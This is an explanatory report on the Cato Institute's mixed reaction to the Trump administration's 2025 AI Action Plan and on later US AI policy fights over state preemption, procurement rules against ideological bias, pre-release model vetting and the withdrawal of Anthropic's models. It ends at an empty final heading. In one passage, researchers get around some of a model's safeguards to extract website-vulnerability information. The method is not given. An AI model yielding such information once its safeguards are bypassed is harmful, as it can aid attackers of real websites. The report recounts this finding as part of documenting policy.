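# The Cato Institute's Mixed Verdict on the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025

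## The plan, the Cato Institute and the verdict of July 2025

The Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. The plan set out how federal agencies should help keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence by cutting regulation, speeding up the construction of data centres and selling American AI abroad. The reaction at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, was mixed. Matt Mittelsteadt, then a technology policy fellow there, praised much of the plan on the day it came out. He objected to one part that would use government spending as leverage over AI companies and another that would use it as leverage over state legislatures.

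### How the plan came about

The plan began with an executive order, a binding instruction from the president to federal agencies, which Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a group of senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining America's "global AI dominance". It also required them to review what agencies had done under Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump had by then revoked, and identify anything that stood in the way of that goal. The order stated that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a theme that returned in July.

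The White House then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a congressional hearing. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, named three authors of the finished plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser. CSET's analysts recognised many of the commenters' proposals in the plan and thought this might explain its largely positive early reception. However, the plan does not mention skilled immigration, which Google and many other commenters had stressed.

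### What is in it, and what was binding

The White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan and grouped them under three "pillars". The longest, "Accelerate AI Innovation", covers deregulation, support for open models, research funding, worker retraining, and the use of AI by civilian agencies and the military. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers permits for data centres and chip factories, the electricity grid, and the protection of critical infrastructure from cyberattack. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers AI exports to allies, tighter export controls (rules that require a government licence to sell certain technology abroad), resistance to Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks.

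None of this was binding on its own. The administration described the document as a set of "policy recommendations", as DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists "Recommended Policy Actions" under each topic, only some of which name a lead agency. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that many provisions lacked a clear timeline, a responsible agency or a source of funding. CSET added that the proposals are limited to the tools available to the federal government and its agencies.

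Trump signed three executive orders the same day, and these did bind agencies:

- In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he told agencies to buy only those language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he set up a programme to back full-stack export packages, meaning bundles of American chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers, with federal loans, guarantees and equity investments.
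- In the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), he promised large data centres and their suppliers faster environmental reviews and permits, along with federal land and financial support.

Government purchasing shows how much it matters whether a policy appears in a plan or an executive order. In the plan, the White House recommends updating the purchasing guidelines so that agencies deal only with developers of "objective" models. Under the order, agency heads "shall" buy only compliant models, and the budget office has 120 days to tell them how. An executive order is still weaker than a statute, because it operates within existing law and the money Congress has provided, and the next president can cancel it. Trump's data-centre order cancelled a Biden order on AI infrastructure that was barely six months old.

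### Cato and its scholars

The Cato Institute, which calls itself nonpartisan, says in its *Mission, Vision, and Principles* that it aims to move public policy towards "individual liberty, limited government, free markets, and peace". An organisation with those commitments has good reason to like a plan to repeal rules, but also to distrust any part of it that uses government money to promote the government's preferred outcomes. Cato's scholars publish their own opinions under their own names.

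Four Cato scholars matter for the AI debate. Matt Mittelsteadt, who wrote the first response to the plan, joined Cato in February 2025. He had earlier been an AI policy fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt* lists him as a former fellow and gives his interests as cybersecurity, emerging technology and open trade in technology. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston* describes her as a senior fellow in technology policy who also teaches law at George Mason and studies how technology interacts with the administrative state. David Inserra works on free expression and technology. Scott Lincicome, a vice president at Cato, covers economics and trade. Much of his writing is about industrial policy, which is government support or direction of chosen industries or firms through subsidies, tariffs, financing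 or ownership.

### The statement of 23 July

The Cato Institute published Mittelsteadt's statement within hours of the plan's release. The statement is about 200 words long and makes six points, four of them favourable.

It opens with the White House's promise to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back. Mittelsteadt cited this review as the chief example of a "much-needed" emphasis on innovation.

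He also welcomed the attention to open-source AI. The plan is concerned here chiefly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer, and much of the help it proposes concerns computing power. Buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with a big cloud provider, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The White House therefore wanted to encourage spot and forward markets for computing time, like those for commodities, and to build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The House Science Committee has since reported that the National Science Foundation will contribute $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to a suite of open models for science led by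 the Allen Institute for AI.

Mittelsteadt was more guarded about AI diplomacy. He wrote that the "stated emphasis" on it "could be essential" because the success of American AI depends on access to foreign markets. He did not comment on the loans and equity investments the administration meant to use to promote exports.

He praised the plan's approach to cybersecurity, his own field, with fewer conditions. He thought the emphasis on cybersecurity, and particularly on helping defenders, fitted the present level of risk. The White House had proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would share intelligence on AI-related threats. It had also called for standards for responding to incidents involving AI systems.

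Mittelsteadt also had objections, and he called the use of government purchasing to shape the ideological leanings of models the "biggest error". He doubted that anyone could define or engineer objectivity, and he expected American companies to lose customers abroad because of the policy. FedScoop, a government technology news site, quoted the "biggest error" line in its report.

His other complaint was about grants. The White House had advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. Mittelsteadt saw this as an attempt to revive the state AI moratorium, a proposed ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws that the Senate had struck from a budget bill earlier that month. He thought the sums were too small to change what states do.

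Mittelsteadt calls all of this "the order", though he is plainly talking about the plan and its orders together. That is understandable in a press statement written the same day, but it can easily mislead readers about what the government had done. The procurement policy and the export programme were in signed orders. The review of federal rules, the help for open-source developers, the cyber proposals and the condition on state grants were recommendations that agencies had yet to act on. One of his two objections was therefore to an instruction with a deadline, and the other was to a recommendation.

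Mittelsteadt also made no general charge of industrial policy in the statement. He criticised two particular uses of federal money, but not the export financing, the financial support for data centres or the federal research investments, which are the obvious targets for such a charge. He also left out tariffs, which is harder to explain because they had taken up about half of his advice to the White House four months earlier.

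### Before and after the statement

That advice was Cato's submission to the public consultation in March. In *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, Mittelsteadt (2025) asked the administration to leave the ideological leanings of AI models to the market and oppose only the bias that governments impose. He also asked it to rethink its tariffs, which would raise the cost of chips, steel and electrical equipment for data centres. On bias, he had in mind Vice President JD Vance's promise, in a speech at a Paris summit in February, that American AI would be free of it. Mittelsteadt had already discussed Vance's demands in the Cato Podcast's *The White House's Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation*.

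In March, before the plan existed, he had already warned against the "biggest error" of July. The administration had received his argument, along with some 10,000 others, and chose a different approach.

After the July statement, Mittelsteadt published a post on Cato's blog on 28 July, "The AI Action Plan: Taking AI Innovation Seriously". On 12 August the Cato Podcast released *From Risk to Innovation* (2025), an episode on the plan with Mittelsteadt and Huddleston.

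### Other free-market reactions

Other groups that favour free markets did call the plan industrial policy, some of them on the day it was released, 23 July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute collected its experts' views that day. Jessica Melugin called the plan a "mixed bag", as Mittelsteadt might have, but the economist Ryan Young saw "corporate welfare" in its export policies. Young said companies might find it more profitable to court the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, than to design better technology. He called this the story of "protectionism and industrial policy every time they are tried".

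Their colleague Wayne Crews went furthest in CEI's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, asking in the subtitle whether the plan amounts to deregulation on paper and industrial policy in practice. He disliked the export subsidies and the AI infrastructure on government-owned sites, and he was uneasy about the information-sharing scheme under Homeland Security, part of the cyber defence that Mittelsteadt had praised. He wanted a national pause on subsidies and federal AI programmes instead of a federal action plan.

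The libertarian magazine Reason reached a similarly mixed verdict. Its article *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation* applauds the deregulation and attacks the "heavy-handed industrial policy". Private investors had put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, so the magazine saw no need for taxpayers to add to it. Among other things, the article objects to a new national research strategy to guide federal AI investment. That strategy appears in the plan's chapter on open-source AI, whose general direction Mittelsteadt had welcomed. The article also cites Lincicome, identified by his Cato title, on the subsidies that the Biden administration promised to the chipmaker Intel. He was discussing Intel rather than the Action Plan, so the article's criticism of the plan is Reason's own.

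The administration's own language gave the critics some support. Trump's data-centre order begins by promising "bold, large-scale industrial plans". A week after the launch, the National Taxpayers Union's *The New U.S. AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* offered a milder version of the same view, that the plan leaned more towards industrial strategy than well-developed regulation.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that also favours light regulation, was much warmer. Its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls the plan a wise course and includes half a sentence regretting the bias provisions as unnecessary regulation. The institute's main worry was that a later administration could undo everything, and it wanted Congress to legislate. A separate article from the institute on the "woke AI" order was more critical and raised the possibility of government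 overreach. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, had only praise in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI*.

On bias, R Street agreed with Mittelsteadt in part, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute agreed less. Crews, at the institute, counted the order on government purchasing among the "steps in the right direction". His colleague Melugin thought it reasonable to take "woke" features out of AI, though she wondered who would distinguish bias from minority opinion. On state AI laws, Mittelsteadt differed from R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Reason. Melugin welcomed the pushback against those laws, R Street considered the grant condition consistent with what Congress had tried to do through the moratorium, and Reason expected it to "kick AI innovation into high gear". Mittelsteadt did not defend the state laws, but he objected that grants would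 neither harmonise the rules nor reduce their number.

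## Cutting federal rules and discouraging state ones

The White House wanted less AI regulation from both the federal government and the states. It could direct federal agencies to repeal their own rules, but only Congress, the courts or the state itself can remove a state law, so it tried to use federal money to discourage such laws. Mittelsteadt welcomed the review of federal rules but rejected this pressure on states, even though he too saw dangers in a patchwork of state laws.

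### Federal rules and the example of the internet

The review of federal rules involves repeals and revisions as well as the request for public comments. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* explains that the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, is to work with agencies to repeal or revise rules, memoranda and other policies that hinder AI.

Cato's case for light regulation draws largely on the history of the internet. In a commentary Cato published soon after the plan, the writer points out that seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms, and partly credits 25 years of light regulation. The writer also argues that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection can deal with much of the harm AI might do. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Juan Londoño, a technology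 policy analyst at Cato, stressed how little regulators can foresee. Thirty years ago, he wrote, none of them expected large e-commerce markets or the many small businesses that now exist only online. Strict early rules might have prevented both.

Londoño acknowledges that critics draw the opposite lesson and blame the hands-off approach for misinformation and political polarisation on social media. It is also hard to know how much of America's success came from light regulation. The Cato commentary credits immigrants with a large share of it, and calls the plan's omission of foreign talent a mistake. It also expresses doubt about the plan's federal role in worker training and its "investments and supports".

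Cato's other argument is that regulation favours large firms over small ones. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers and paperwork whether it has ten customers or ten million. American Action Forum cites a study that put compliance at 17 percent of the total cost of building an AI system. Large companies can absorb this cost and may even lobby for rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford, according to the Cato commentary. Its example, that rules based on a model's size or computing power favour large firms, is less convincing, because a rule that applies only above a certain size spares the smallest developers.

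The review has produced little so far. The White House's science office asked for public comments in September 2025, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center's audit of progress up to 27 August 2026. The audit names no federal rule that an agency has repealed as a result. Across the whole plan, it found that the administration had completed a public output for seven of 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54, and was still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records.

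### Open-weight models

Support for open-weight models fits the concern about small firms, because a start-up can adapt a published model instead of paying to train its own. The Cato commentary counts promoting open-source AI among the plan's most sensible aims. It also argues that regulation could hardly stop people from using freely downloadable tools.

That last point is also an argument against publishing weights, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The Wilson Center reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has repeatedly called open models inherently unsafe. Nvidia and other American companies responded by forming an Open Secure AI Alliance.

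The administration has given the most practical help with access to computers. The National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. The government has not created the spot or forward market for computing time that the plan proposed. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on private platforms for financing computing infrastructure. These are not the market the plan proposed, and they may not help academics much.

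### From the moratorium to grant conditions

The state AI moratorium would have directly stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, according to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*, so the White House turned to a weaker measure that did not need a new vote in Congress.

The condition on AI grants covered discretionary funding, which agencies have some freedom to allocate, and the budget office would work with agencies to apply it, according to the IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan, as quoted in Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), would keep AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules but leave states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Much would therefore depend on who decided which laws were prudent.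 Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Construction Dive that it was too early to assess the policy because agencies had not explained what conditions they would attach.

Mittelsteadt shared the administration's worry about conflicting state laws. The Cato Institute lists "The Safety Risks of the Coming AI Regulatory Patchwork" as related commentary below his July statement. The American Action Forum counted around 700 AI bills introduced in the states in 2024, and a company that sells nationwide may have to comply with every one that passes.

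But he expected the sums to be too small to stop states from keeping their laws and giving up the money. Under the condition, an agency choosing between two research projects would still have to consider their states' laws as well as the projects' merits, and might pass over the better one.

The administration could put more money at stake to influence states, but a court may treat the condition as unconstitutional coercion if it leaves them no real choice. American Action Forum warns of this risk, citing a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funds, which pay for poorer people's health care, to make them expand the programme.

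### The order of December 2025

Trump did raise the stakes on 11 December 2025, in an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order did not preempt any state law, and could not have done so, as LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains. It gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states, which the law firm Baker Botts describes:

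- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- A new litigation task force at the Justice Department would challenge state laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden interstate commerce.
- Commerce would withhold certain broadband funds, estimated at about $21 billion, from states that kept onerous laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The theory is that a state which makes developers alter truthful outputs to reduce bias is forcing them to deceive consumers. Commentators called it untested.

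Legal experts thought the order was unlikely to survive in court, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce was supposed to publish its list by 11 March but had not done so by 27 March, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Until the list appeared, states could not be sure which laws put their broadband money at risk. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That act is the only state law the order names.

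States meanwhile continued to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

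Mittelsteadt's prediction has therefore held up fairly well. Three large states have frontier AI laws even though the administration threatened far more than their AI grants. It added broadband money to the threat, which suggests that it did not expect AI grants to be enough either. However, these laws don't show whether the threat led legislators to weaken bills or not introduce them. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, warned that states considering rules on privacy or transparency might hold back for fear of the administration's lawyers.

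The other half of his prediction, that the policy would distort grants, has less evidence behind it. Tying broadband money to AI law is the kind of "ulterior motive" he complained about. But the Wilson Center's audit, which describes the link between state AI laws and federal grant policy, gives no example of a state losing money as a result.

### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If the federal government removes state rules without replacing them, people may have no specific protection against some harms. In their joint letter *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues list deepfakes, job losses and the exploitation of vulnerable workers and consumers among those harms. Most of the signatories are state legislators, from New York, Maryland, Virginia, Colorado,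 Minnesota and Vermont.

American Action Forum, which itself prefers light regulation, adds that states can try different approaches and copy those that work. This is a good reply to the argument that nobody can foresee how AI will develop. If regulators know so little, letting several states experiment before Congress sets one national rule has some value.

The new frontier laws also partly avoid Cato's objection about small firms. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Illinois audits are for large developers. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. A developer may have to report a serious incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three, and will soon need an auditor for Illinois. Companies of that size can afford this, but it is not clear that the public gains much from the differences between the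 states' rules.

### A framework for Congress

In March 2026 the White House brought the issue back to Congress with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked legislators to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with one national standard. States would keep their powers over matters such as child protection, fraud and the location of data centres.

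This was closer to what Cato scholars wanted because a federal statute, unlike grants, could harmonise the rules. Kevin Frazier, an adjunct research fellow at Cato, backed the framework in a Cato statement the same day. He warned that if states kept regulating out of fear, the country's hopes for AI would "drown in red tape".

A longer Cato Institute assessment, also published that day, argues on constitutional grounds that the federal government should take the lead on model development, because developers train and release models for the whole country. States can keep their general powers to protect residents and decide how land is used. Under that division, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably be among the first to be displaced, because they regulate developers. The assessment also praises the framework for giving parents more control over children's use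 of AI, for opening more federal data to researchers, and for "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules.

One of the author's two main doubts about the details concerned "privacy protective" age checks. To find out which users are children, a service has to check everyone, including adults who would rather remain anonymous. Hundreds of computer scientists had recently signed a letter about the risks, and the author suspected that privacy-protective age verification was a contradiction in terms.

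The other doubt concerned copyright. The White House wanted the courts to decide whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which requires no permission from the owner. The author wanted Congress to declare that it does. The largest developers already have vast collections of data, while a start-up has to raise money without knowing whether its training will be ruled legal. The author was again concerned about small firms, but here wanted Congress to act sooner.

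Opponents objected to the preemption itself. Saubestre (2026), in *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, argued that it would have an outsized impact even though the White House had listed it last. The Economic Policy Institute had already said, in response to the December order, that a national framework would help only if it set a high minimum standard. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised to turn the framework into law, and in early June a bipartisan draft bill proposed to preempt certain state laws temporarily.

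### Government access to models before release

By then the administration was reconsidering its light-touch approach to AI regulation. New models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses cheaply and quickly, and some officials feared attacks on essential infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

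Londoño responded to this change of mood in the Washington Examiner on 29 May 2026. He thought the administration's original approach was right, and wrote that officials could hardly claim to have a policy if they abandoned their approach whenever the technology improved. He preferred the voluntary testing already being done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that had agreements with most frontier developers to examine their models before launch. In his view, this testing gave the government and the public early warning of risks without a licensing system.

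Trump signed an order on 2 June that stayed fairly close to this. Much of it is about protecting government computer systems (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It also created a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump had postponed signing it in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (IAPP, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*).

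Commentators disagreed about whether the order went too far or not far enough. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats it as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulation, and the writer in Just Security wanted the reviews to be compulsory. Londoño, quoted in Vigliarolo's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* (2026), called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction, though he worried about how much discretion it gave officials. The order did not clearly define which models it covered, and it gave the government a say in which partners could use them early. He said officials could use those powers against companies that had fallen out with the administration.

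### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Department of War. The order required the company to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

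Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about weaknesses in websites. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cited a security expert who thought such information was much more useful to defenders than to attackers. But Frazier objected mainly to the procedure. The public had learned of the decision from Anthropic, and developers had no warning that the government would use export controls this way. He also doubted that the controls were meant to cover AI models, and he asked why other companies with similar models had not received an order if dangerous cyber capabilities justified this one.

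The legal question is closer than Frazier's post suggests. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a frequent co-author of Frazier's, found the government's authority "plausible" though the facts were murky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. It notes that in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights. This removed what might have been a clearer legal basis for the administration's own action.

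Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Other supporters of light regulation were also alarmed. Adam Thierer saw a "vibe shift" in the administration and said its first priority now appeared to be taking down Anthropic, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

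Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. In the title of a Cato Institute release, Londoño said the framework "won't reassure anyone". He thought the White House had not worked out what the testing was for. The secrecy also undermines the case he had made for CAISI in May, since a test does little to reassure the public if people don't know what it involves.

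Conner's October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". No law requires developers to submit models for review, so this is not licensing in the ordinary sense, but refusing is risky because developers now know that Commerce can force a model off the market. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and probably some right of appeal.

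Cato's scholars have not opposed every federal safety measure since then. On 29 September Trump published an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considered the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. A week later, his *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argued that limits on officials' power to punish AI companies were as urgent as limits on the companies.

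He and Frazier have both looked to Congress for a solution. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the midterm elections, Londoño (2026) noted that some members of the incoming Congress wanted heavy regulation. He hoped that the threat of a presidential veto would push them towards a lighter law.

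## Using government purchases to shape what AI models say

The federal government buys so much technology that it can influence AI without regulating it. On 23 July 2025, Trump told agencies to use their spending against "woke" AI, a policy Mittelsteadt called the biggest error in that day's announcement. In 2026, the Department of War went further and tried to cut off one supplier, Anthropic, after a disagreement over contract terms. Cato backed Anthropic in court.

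### How the order works

In its order of 23 July, the White House blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distortions such as an AI model changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. David Sacks, who designed the order with fellow White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the biases it targeted, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

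Agencies may buy only language models developed in line with the two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

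The last exception lets developers meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A model with declared leanings might therefore still qualify.

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

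Vought set no test that a model must pass. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, help for users, and a channel for complaints. If an agency thinks its planned use calls for more, it can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. These further requests are optional, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes measuring and disclosing political bias as mandatory for vendors. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

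A vendor that breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem can lose the contract. Under Trump's order, it must then pay for the removal of its model. The guidance does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. It also does not cover national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them.

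Trump's order gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma, while Vought's version of the same principle leaves the example out. The omission makes the principle more even-handed but gives purchasing officers even less guidance on what counts as a dogma.

### Mittelsteadt's case against it

Mittelsteadt raised several separate objections across his March 2025 comments and his statement of 23 July, and some have held up better than others.

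He called objectivity philosophically "elusive." The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, went further, telling Axios that the standard was so vague that the administration could "weaponize" it for its own ideological ends. This is a serious problem for contested political questions, but a less serious one for some of the failures that prompted the order. People can recognize a historically inaccurate picture of a medieval pope without a theory of objectivity. Vought mostly avoided the problem by asking vendors for information instead of defining neutrality.

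Mittelsteadt argued on technical grounds that developers cannot fully remove bias from probabilistic systems trained on vast, varied data, and that testing every possible answer would cost too much. In March, he pointed out that even xAI warned users to expect some offensive or inaccurate answers. By July, he was making the stronger claim that technical efforts to contain perceived bias "have yet to work".

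Two developers published measurements later that year that bear on both claims. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically charged. A language model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

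Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November, instead compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that the company wrote on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help from opposing political viewpoints, and one of Anthropic's own models judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of the pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Meta's Llama 4 on 66.

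These results support what Mittelsteadt wrote in March, because no model was free of bias. They count against his stronger claim in July, because OpenAI reduced the bias it measured from one generation to the next, and the wide gap between Llama 4 and the rest suggests that a developer's choices matter. However, both companies designed their own tests and used their own models as graders. Anthropic's test also measures even-handedness rather than truth, so a model that argued equally well for both sides of a question with a clear factual answer would score well and could still fail the truth-seeking principle.

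He argued that ideological compliance would slow releases by requiring more testing and safeguards. To show how fast the industry was moving in early 2025, he cited OpenAI's release of its own Deep Research tool six weeks after Google's. The guidance is less demanding than he feared, because large developers already publish most of what agencies must request. It could still become a nuisance, because Vought asked agencies to consider requiring new disclosures whenever a vendor adds features to a model under contract. Resellers may have more trouble than developers because they depend on developers for the information. The best-known delays of 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5, were unrelated to the order on bias.

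Mittelsteadt also thought the market was already dealing with the problem. Anthropic drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights to guide its models, xAI promised "Reasoning from First Principles", and open-source models gave users more choice. This is a good argument against regulating what private customers can buy, but it is weaker for government purchases, because a citizen who asks an agency's chatbot a question can't choose which model answers. An agency that picks a model for its neutrality is also, in a sense, using the market he describes.

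His last argument was that, if the policy did change American models, foreign customers would not want models shaped by Washington's "whims". Trump predicted the opposite at the signing, saying that other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models either. Neither man cited evidence from foreign customers.

A developer could avoid the difficulty by selling the government a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But the guidance allows agencies to ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with another government's rules, including European law. A developer that also sells in Europe might then have to explain its European changes to American agencies.

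### May the government choose what it buys?

The administration's main defence is that it is only acting as a customer. The White House accepts in the order that government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, but says it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason that limiting the principles to models the government buys "solves most of the concerns everyone was worried about".

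The law professor Alan Rozenshtein broadly agreed on the law. He concluded that the order was probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, though imperfectly expressed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. He saw its mix of political rhetoric and technocratic policy as the kind of compromise needed to make rational policy under an "irrational regime".

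The R Street Institute also thought the order unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment or change the course of the market. It worried more about the precedent, because "top-down" and "bias" have no formal definitions, and each administration could reinterpret them to pursue a different kind of speech. R Street also found the order hard to reconcile with the administration's own view that government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, a news report carried by WCCB Charlotte, compares the policy with China's efforts to make AI systems reflect the ruling party's values. The comparison exaggerates what the order can do, since an American developer is still free to sell a model that the government won't buy.

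That freedom makes Chilson's point persuasive. The Supreme Court has also held, as the Center for Democracy and Technology noted, that the government can't use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract. Mittelsteadt's complaint was partly that the policy was unwise, and a lawful purchasing policy can still be a mistake. But his fear that the government would shape the industry depends on developers changing the models they sell to everyone. An order limited to federal contracts makes that less likely, though a large enough customer can still cause it unintentionally.

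### Anthropic and the Department of War

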